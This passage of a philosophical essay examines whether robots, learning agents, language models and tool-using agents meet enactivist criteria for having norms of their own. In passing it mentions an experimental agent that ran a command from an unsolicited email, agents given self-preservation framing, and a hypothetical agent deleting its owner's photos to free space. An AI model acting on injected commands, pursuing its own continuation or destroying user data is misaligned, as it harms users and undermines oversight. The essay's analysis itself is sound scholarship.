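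Santos and colleagues imposed even more, because during evolution they gave robots higher scores for failing with swapped sensors in the first half of their lives and succeeding in the second. This gave the researchers an adaptation to study, but they had selected for the robots' initial difficulty as well as their recovery. The experiment shows how one network can accommodate two situations, but it gives no reason to think that failing to reach the light was bad for the robot.

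### Machines that monitor their own condition

Other researchers have tried to connect a robot's behaviour to something it needs. Chris Melhuish and colleagues built EcoBot-II, which runs on fuel cells containing live microbes that break down food such as dead flies. Melhuish and colleagues call this a symbiosis between microbes and a robot, and Froese and Ziemke agree. The microbes have a metabolism, but when they die, the robot merely stops moving.

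Froese and Ziemke then imagine an improved version that finds all its own food. It would need power to forage, and foraging would be its only source of power. They suggest that the autonomous system would then be the pattern of activity that the robot and its surroundings support, not the robot itself. This is why their first principle includes the phrase "at some level of description". They admit that nobody knows how to identify an autonomous system in such an abstract domain. This approach also risks identifying too many autonomous systems, since the control centre of an electricity grid depends on its own success in the same circular way.

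In their 2019 paper *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and propose that its overriding goal should be to preserve itself. They want engineers to make robots from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot could register damage to its body and act to keep its condition within limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect that such a robot would need to develop feelings to guide its behaviour.

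A soft robot would have at least one advantage over the homeostat, because a torn limb works less well whatever threshold an engineer writes into the program. But the robot wouldn't make its limbs, and a material that sealed its own tears would do so whether or not the robot was active. The goal of self-preservation would also come from the designers, who could just as easily program the robot to walk into a fire. Detecting danger to oneself doesn't obviously require feelings either. A computer that shuts down when its processor overheats detects a threat to its own hardware, and few people think it feels anything.

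Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives a more detailed plan, with uses such as dementia care and rehabilitation in mind. Interoception is the sensing and regulation of the body's internal state. The plan divides it into three modules:

- The **homeostatic** module keeps variables such as battery charge and motor temperature within preferred ranges.
- The **allostatic** module predicts threats to those variables and makes the machine act more cautiously in advance, rather like a gut feeling.
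- The **enactive** module explores, and favours actions that teach the machine how its own condition changes as well as how the world works.

One of the formulas for the homeostatic module is

*r* = *r*_task − λ*c*,

where *r* is the total reward, *r*_task is the reward for the task, *c* measures how far the internal variables are outside their ranges, and λ sets how much this matters. Suppose a care robot should keep its battery above 30 per cent, and *c* is the number of percentage points below that. Delivering a tray earns a reward of 3 but would leave the battery at 10 per cent, so *c* would be 20. Going to the charger earns nothing and costs nothing. If λ is 0.1, delivering the tray scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot delivers it. If λ is 0.2, the score is 3 − 4 = −1, so the robot recharges.

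Candia-Rivera suggests that this formula may keep task success from compensating for serious internal instability. But subtraction can't guarantee this, because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty. The framework also has a layer that combines the three modules and prioritizes stability, which would solve the problem if it worked as a strict limit. Either way, the designer chooses the ranges and how much each variable counts. To test the framework, Candia-Rivera proposes comparing the full system with versions that lack one or two modules, and predicts that the three together will achieve more than their separate benefits would suggest.

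These tests could show that the machine is more reliable, which is all Candia-Rivera claims. He says that artificial systems have no existential concern, and he wants fixed safety limits on how far a machine can adjust its own goals. Users of a robot that looks after someone with dementia should probably want its norms to be imposed.

### Simulated and chemical cells

Simulated cells come closer to meeting the first principle. Bourgine and Stewart modelled a spherical cell with four kinds of component:

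1. *A* enters from outside, and two *A*s combine into a *B* at the inner surface of the membrane.
2. The membrane consists of *C*s. These decay into *D*s, which drift away and leave holes.
3. A *B* that meets a hole can turn into a *C* and fill it. If the hole is too large, *B*s may escape instead.

The membrane speeds up the reaction that makes *B*s and keeps them inside the cell, and the *B*s repair the membrane. If the cell falls apart, it is because it loses *B*s faster than it can use them for repairs, not because a rule sets the hole size at which it dies.

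Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a two-dimensional cell based on the 1974 model by Varela, Maturana and Uribe. They let pieces of the membrane move, join it and drop out. In uniform surroundings, the cell wandered at random. When one side had more raw material, the cell moved toward it, because its membrane broke and repaired itself more often on the opposite side. Froese and Ziemke describe this as a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own, since Ikegami and Suzuki hadn't given the cell any sensor or motor.

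However, the cell's climb up the gradient isn't a response to a shortage of material, so the cell isn't adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. When pieces drop out of the membrane more often, the cell becomes rounder and follows the gradient faster. Froese and Ziemke suggest a possible next step in which the cell's own state controls how often pieces drop out, so that the cell could regulate its movement.

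Chemists don't have to program decay, because real membranes break down on their own. In 2001, Luisi's group made microscopic fatty-acid bubbles, or vesicles, with two competing reactions, one producing membrane molecules and the other destroying them. Depending on the speeds of the reactions, the vesicles grew, stayed much the same or collapsed. In 2007, Martin Hanczyc and colleagues reported oil droplets that swam through alkaline water, powered by a reaction at their surface, and could follow a chemical gradient. In 2025, Sai Krishna Katla, Chenyu Lin and Juan Pérez-Mercader used green light to drive a reaction between nonbiological molecules. The products assembled into vesicles, which grew and gave rise to new ones.

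Each of these systems does something that cells do, and physical limits determine how long it can continue. But chemists set the balance between the two reactions in the first system, loaded the fuel into the droplets and supplied the light for the third. Organisms also depend on supplies they don't produce, so this help matters less than the lack of regulation. None of these experiments showed a vesicle or droplet that detected its own decline and changed its behaviour to reverse it.

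### The designer's difficulty

These attempts seem to leave the designer with a dilemma. If she sets the viability limits herself, she imposes the norm. If the limits have to emerge, she can only arrange the conditions and can't decide what will be good or bad for the system. Froese and Ziemke accept the second option, and even say that the designer should have no direct influence on the agent.

This demand is too strong. If a chemist built a copy of a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would need sugar, just like the copy that lightning happened to assemble. So a system's norms aren't imposed on it just because someone designed it. The designer can specify every part, as long as the limit follows from how the parts keep one another going.

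She can sometimes calculate the limit too. In Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated protocell, the concentration *A* of metabolic molecules has to stay above 1.76 when the food concentration is 1.4. A designer who wanted a higher limit could make the molecules decay 20 per cent faster, so that

d*A*/d*t* = −0.075*A*³ + 0.5*FA*² − 1.2*A*.

With *F* at 1.4, the protocell would now die if *A* fell below 2.26, and in a healthy one *A* would settle at 7.07 instead of 7.57. Unlike a thermostat's owner, the designer can change this limit only by making a different protocell.

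It is harder to make such a system value something useful. Brewers have long faced this problem with yeast, which has norms of its own that don't include making beer. They get alcohol by giving the yeast sugar and keeping out air, because it then produces alcohol as waste. An engineer could similarly build a cleaning robot that lived on dirt. Cleaning would be good for the robot, but only as a way of feeding, and it might do better by leaving the kitchen for a compost heap. If the engineer added a rule against leaving, that rule would be her norm rather than the robot's own.

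The more adaptive a system is, the less its designer can rely on tying its survival to a task. The system may find a way to maintain itself that doesn't involve the task, and if it also forms habits, it may acquire norms that nobody planned. Being switched off permanently would also be bad for it by its own standard, whatever its owner thought. The designer can still predict what a simple system needs, and can shape a complex one by controlling its surroundings, but she can't reset a norm at will if it belongs to the system.

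### Metabolism, other materials and simulation

Jonas traced all intrinsic value to metabolism. If he was right, robots made of metal and plastic can't have norms of their own, and only the chemists' approach could work. Froese and Ziemke treat metabolism as one form of a more general organisation, and leave open whether other forms would suffice. They add that agency may require certain matter and energy as well as a certain organisation. The argument from self-maintenance supports the more general view, because none of its steps depends on carbon or cells. It requires a system that has to keep producing itself, and it doesn't rule out a machine that continually rebuilds its own parts. Existing robots don't rebuild themselves in this way, and batteries or damage sensors are no substitute for doing so.

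Another possibility is to ground norms in behaviour. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses the proposal to build artificial agents with sensorimotor autonomy. This would be far easier than building a metabolism, since Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot already has simple habits that maintain themselves. But the proposal is only as plausible as the claim that habits can create norms in something that isn't alive, and the human evidence can't establish that.

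Enactivists also disagree about whether a simulation could have norms. Froese and Ziemke set the question aside and use simulations as thought experiments whose consequences are too complicated to work out by hand. On this view, Ikegami and Suzuki's simulated cell can show that feeding behaviour could arise from self-production, even if nothing is good or bad for the cell.

In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how an organism evaluates its own condition. If it does so through structural changes, and something else has to evaluate those changes, the explanation never ends. If a blind mechanism is enough, one can describe it formally, and it is unclear what else a mind would need. Anyone who appeals to experience instead has to explain where the experience comes from.

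An enactivist can stop the regress by accepting that the mechanism is blind, as Barandiaran and Egbert do for their protocell. The mechanism's response to food is good or bad because of its effect on the protocell. The enactivist must then accept that a computer can reproduce the whole process of evaluation. But the simulated cell need not have a norm, because a norm depends on what the process maintains as well as how it works. If precariousness requires physical work, even a perfectly accurate simulation won't have norms of its own, and engineers who want a system that does will have to build a cell out of something that can fall apart.

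## Whether today's robots, learning agents and language models meet the criteria

The enactive criteria concern how a system is organised, so good performance can't show that a system meets them. An engineered capsule might swim through sugar solution exactly as a bacterium does, but run on a sealed battery and never replace any of its parts. Someone watching the two through a microscope for an hour couldn't tell them apart, yet only the bacterium would benefit from the sugar. Di Paolo said in 2005 that no test of a system's responses could decide the matter. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise holds that a system that behaves like an agent isn't one if it lacks the right internal mechanism.

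The enactive definitions come down to four questions that one can ask about any machine:

1. Does it produce and maintain itself?
2. Would its processes stop or run down without one another?
3. Does it regulate itself by how it stands to its own limits?
4. Does it modulate its coupling with the world on that basis?

Behaviour still provides evidence about regulation and modulation, but only if someone varies what the system needs and checks whether its behaviour follows.

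### A robot that recharges itself

Many household robots return to a dock when their batteries run low. Suppose one uses 1 per cent of its charge a minute, works up to 10 minutes from its dock and turns back at 15 per cent. This rule works until hair clogs the wheels and the 10-minute trip back takes 20 minutes, so the robot runs flat on the way. A better robot would track how much charge its recent trips had used and turn back earlier as they used more. It would then register how close it was to running flat and act in time.

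Driving and charging also depend on each other, because the robot needs charge to drive and has to drive to the dock to charge. If it runs flat under a sofa, both stop. But its motors, sensors and program stay as they were, and an owner who finds it a month later can get it working again by putting it on the dock. The robot is therefore avoiding a limit on its activity rather than on its existence.

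In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) suggest battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates for self-maintenance in an artificial agent, without choosing between them. The docking robot shows why battery state isn't enough. Hardware integrity would come closer to self-maintenance if the robot made its own replacement parts, but a robot that only avoids falling downstairs is protecting hardware that people produced.

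Artificial neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A robot that never stopped learning might therefore keep a skill only by continuing to use it. If using each skill also gave the robot occasions to practise the others, its skills could form a closed and precarious network, as a cyclist's do. One could still dispute whether such a network gives norms of its own to something that isn't alive.

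### A learning agent and its reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, and Rafiee separate whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from where its standard comes from. A program that learns from labelled examples can't check whether an answer is right unless someone supplies the label. A classical planning program can check whether it has reached its goal, but usually gets only a yes or no. A thermostat can measure how far the temperature is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learning program can also evaluate what its behaviour leads to later.

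In one standard method, the program estimates the total future reward *V*(*s*) that it can expect from each situation *s*. When it moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it calculates

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose *V*(*s*) is 5, *V*(*s*′) is 3, γ is 0.9 and the program receives no reward. Then δ is 2.7 − 5, or −2.3. The negative result means that the program's prospects are worse than it had estimated, even if nothing bad has happened yet. This resembles the way an adaptive organism distinguishes a dangerous tendency before it reaches its viability boundary.

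But Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that the reward function still comes from outside. If an engineer reverses the sign of every reward, the program will learn to seek what it used to avoid, and it will keep running just as long. Some programs instead reward themselves for learning to predict or control their surroundings better. Rafiee and Sutton see this as a step towards standards centred on the agent, though not as full autonomy. A designer still decided that learning should count as success, and a program that stops learning is no closer to breaking down.

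Rewarding survival doesn't remove the difficulty either. A simulated creature might die when its store of energy reaches zero, but the program that learns from its death is never in danger. The program keeps what it has learned and starts again with a new creature, and it may do this thousands of times before it learns to keep one alive.

### A language model answering prompts

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training has tuned to predict the next piece of text. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, assess such models by the three conditions of the 2009 definition. They conclude that the models lack individuality, partly because it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the network, the network itself or the computer, which works the same way whatever it processes. None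 of these is a product of the model's own activity.

Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure for finding closed networks also finds none in a language model. The conversation depends on the weights, because deleting them would stop it, but deleting the conversation would leave the weights unchanged. Each new word depends on the words before it, but later words do nothing to maintain earlier ones. The words therefore form a chain rather than a loop, and nothing has gone wrong when the chain ends.

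Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that the models have norms of their own, because training measures errors against an external standard. They add that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked but doesn't notice them otherwise. This second point holds less well now, since models trained to reason before answering often correct themselves without being asked. The first point doesn't depend on the second, because a model that corrects a sum is still applying a standard it acquired in training.

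Language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the process, but each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can influence what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to something rolling downhill that can reshape the landscape as it goes. They call the model a "library-that-talks". Its answers have the structure of purposeful writing because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

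In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that "AI agent" is a misnomer, because an algorithm always works on behalf of someone else. He thinks that making models larger won't make them agents, since agency depends on organisation and not on scale. In a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are themselves made by reading genes, and they fold into working shapes only inside the cell's regulated interior. Computer engineers instead try to make a program as independent as possible of the machine that runs it. Jaeger accepts that programmers can imitate such closure, for instance with formal systems whose operations rewrite their own rules, but says that current AI doesn't work this way.

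This is a good argument about the organisation of present models. It gives less support to Jaeger's claim that a language model will never set its own goals. He reasons that such a model is, by definition, a program for a particular task. But a system that began with someone else's task could in principle come to maintain itself. Jaeger also expects that algorithms will not be able to handle ambiguous and ill-defined problems. He thinks they exist in a closed, formal world where every problem is well-defined, whereas most problems organisms face are not. This is a prediction about performance, which can be tested on newer systems.

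### An agent with tools, memory and a budget

Developers extend a language model by letting it store notes, make plans, check its work, use software and cooperate with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the result to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and gets by with notes and photographs. They think these extensions give the model more influence over its interactions, but neither individuality nor norms of its own. They also thought it was too early to say whether such systems could even act as if they were agents, because small errors build up over a long task when nobody corrects them.

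In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) describe six agents that they left running on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigned tasks. The language model behind each agent retains nothing between sessions, so the agent keeps a memory and a set of files about who it is and how to act. It reads these at the start of each session and can rewrite them. The agents wrote essays, composed music, built websites and warned one another about a fraudulent marketplace. They also made mistakes. For example, one ran a command from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. Their record counts against Jaeger's prediction about ill-defined problems, but it doesn't affect his claim about organisation.

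Masumori and colleagues gave the agents a budget to serve as a metabolism. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. About five weeks later, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays for $5.

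The agent's activity and its files form a loop of sorts. The agent writes the files, and without them the language model would still run, but not as that agent. The files aren't precarious, though, since they would stay on the disk unchanged if the agent never ran again. Money is a better candidate, because an agent that earned the money it runs on would stop without it, and most of its income would stop without the agent. But sami's book could keep selling after sami stopped, and an agent that runs out of money doesn't decay, since a new payment can restart it with its memory intact.

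The agents responded to shortages by saving, waiting and changing strategy. At first they woke every five minutes, which used up most of the daily budget, so the researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that sleeps longer when money is short is regulating itself in relation to a limit, and the limit is fairly real because somebody has to pay for the computing. In this respect the agent is like the docking robot that turns back earlier when its trips use more energy.

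It is less clear that the agents were responding to their own needs. The software originally included an instruction to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this instruction and described the agents as artificial life. The agents then sent far more messages on their own initiative, though they had needed money before the change too. The researchers altered other things during the experiment and can't separate the effects, but they think the new description plausibly explains much of the increase. If so, the agents' initiative depended heavily on how people had described them.

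The researchers also report that the agents became individuals, meaning that a statistical measure increasingly separated what one agent wrote on its own from what the others wrote. This is different from individuality in the 2009 definition, because agents can write about different things without producing themselves. Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis for their system. They found that a language model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding and solving the problems that would help it persist.

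*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) also classifies persistent personal agents as not precarious, but it counts "homeostatic agents" as precarious and treats precariousness as a condition that engineers can build into a system and inspect. Engineers can make a machine's continued running depend on what it does, as it already does for the docking robot, but that robot's parts don't need one another to last.

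### People and groups that work with machines

People who work with a language-model agent have norms of their own, so a person and the machine might together form an agent. Tomczyk argues that a person and a device become a single system when each continuously affects the other during a task. She thinks this system can meet all three conditions of the 2009 definition, although only the person is alive and the system meets the conditions because of the person. She draws on Fred Cummins, who suggested treating the kitten and its mother as one system, so that the source of the kitten's movement is inside the system.

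But two things can affect each other continuously without needing each other to exist. A programmer can carry on, more slowly, if her AI agent stops working, and the agent's files remain when she goes on holiday. Cummins's suggestion also weakens the individuality condition, because a system no longer determines its own boundary if an observer can enlarge it to include the source of an action. It seems better to say that the programmer acts through the machine.

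A programmer might come to depend on a language model so much that she can't write a program without it. Her habits would then depend on the model, as a guitarist's depend on a guitar, but the model wouldn't depend on her habits. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a subtler effect. When software completes a writer's sentences as she types, she may accept words as her own before she has thought of them. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms between the person and the machine. The writer can still reject a suggestion that isn't what she meant, so the norm remains hers, but she controls the interaction less than she would with a pen.

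Stapleton and Froese (2015) consider groups in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, including simulated flocks whose members follow rules to avoid collisions, match their neighbours' speed and stay near the centre. They argue that such a flock has no norms because it exists while its members follow the rules and disperses when they don't, so it can't do better or worse. An ant colony is a more plausible candidate because it keeps its food supply and temperature within limits, and its specialised members can't survive alone. Groups of software agents don't meet the criteria at either level, since neither the agents nor the group make themselves into individuals.

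By this reasoning, a company that develops AI models may be a better candidate for agency than its models. Revenue from the models pays for the computers and staff that keep them running and produce new ones. Tomczyk reports John Mingers's objection that a social group can't be autopoietic because it doesn't produce its members. The objection applies to the company's employees but not to its models. But even if the company had norms, they wouldn't be the models' norms. Retiring an old model might be good for the company, much as an embryo benefits when the cells between its fingers die.

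### The functionalist defence of artificial goals

A functionalist can deny that self-production is relevant to having goals. On this view, a system has a goal if it represents an outcome, chooses actions that would bring it about and changes its plan when something gets in the way. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that this view makes it hard to deny that language models are agents. For example, a model can conclude from a forecast of rain, as a person would, that one should take an umbrella. The philosopher Luciano Floridi says such systems have "agency without intelligence".

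A language-model agent seems to have a goal in this sense if it spends a day repairing a program, keeps a list of remaining faults and tries a second method when the first fails. It doesn't matter that someone else assigned the goal, because people get many of their goals from parents and employers and can pursue them as seriously as goals they chose themselves.

The functionalist is right that, in one ordinary sense of "goal", a system can have goals even if nothing matters to it. If an agent deletes its owner's photographs to free up disk space, we can explain the deletion by saying that the agent was trying to free up space. But having a goal in this sense doesn't imply that failure is bad for the agent. An employee may lose her livelihood if she fails at a task, whereas a program can simply receive another one. The argument from self-maintenance might explain this difference, but it doesn't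 show that a system with nothing at stake can't have goals.

Another functionalist might accept the enactive questions and argue that some machines partly meet the criteria. Candia-Rivera distinguishes enactivists who tie autonomy to metabolism from more permissive ones who allow for synthetic self-maintenance. On the permissive view, an agent that maintained its memory, repaired its code and paid for its computing could be partly closed. Stapleton and Froese also treat agency as a matter of degree and point out that even a bacterium sometimes drifts passively.

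Software does decay in one sense, because a program that relies on outside services can stop working when those services change. An agent that kept updating its own code would be counteracting this. Researchers could look for closure in such an agent as follows:

1. They stop the agent and leave its code, memory and accounts alone. If these depend on its activity, they should become unusable over time.
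2. They restart it and block one kind of upkeep, such as code repair. Other kinds should then fail too.
3. They withdraw human help. In the OpenLife experiment, people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested.
4. They remove all mention of survival from its instructions and change what it needs, for example by making storage more expensive than computing. Its behaviour should follow the change.

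An agent that passed these tests would have a much better claim to norms of its own than any current system, although a strict enactivist could still object that it doesn't maintain the chips it runs on. Resistance to being switched off wouldn't be enough, since an agent could have learned that from stories about people and robots who want to survive.

For present systems, the four questions have these answers:

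| Case | Does it produce and maintain itself? | Would its processes stop without one another? | Does it regulate itself by its own limits? | Does it modulate its coupling on that basis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that docks when its battery is low | No | Driving and charging would, but its parts would last | Only its charge, which limits its activity and not its existence | Only to recharge |
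| Reinforcement-learning agent | No | No | No, it evaluates its behaviour by a reward that someone else defined | No, it changes its behaviour to obtain that reward |
| Language model answering prompts | No | No | No | No, though its own words influence what it writes next |
| Language-model agent with tools and memory | Only its notes and sometimes parts of its code | Mostly not, since its files last without it | Partly, if it has to keep within a budget | Partly, if it saves or seeks income |
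| Person working with such an agent | The person does, but the pair doesn't | The person's would, but she and the machine can each exist without the other | The person does | The person does, though the machine can reduce her control |
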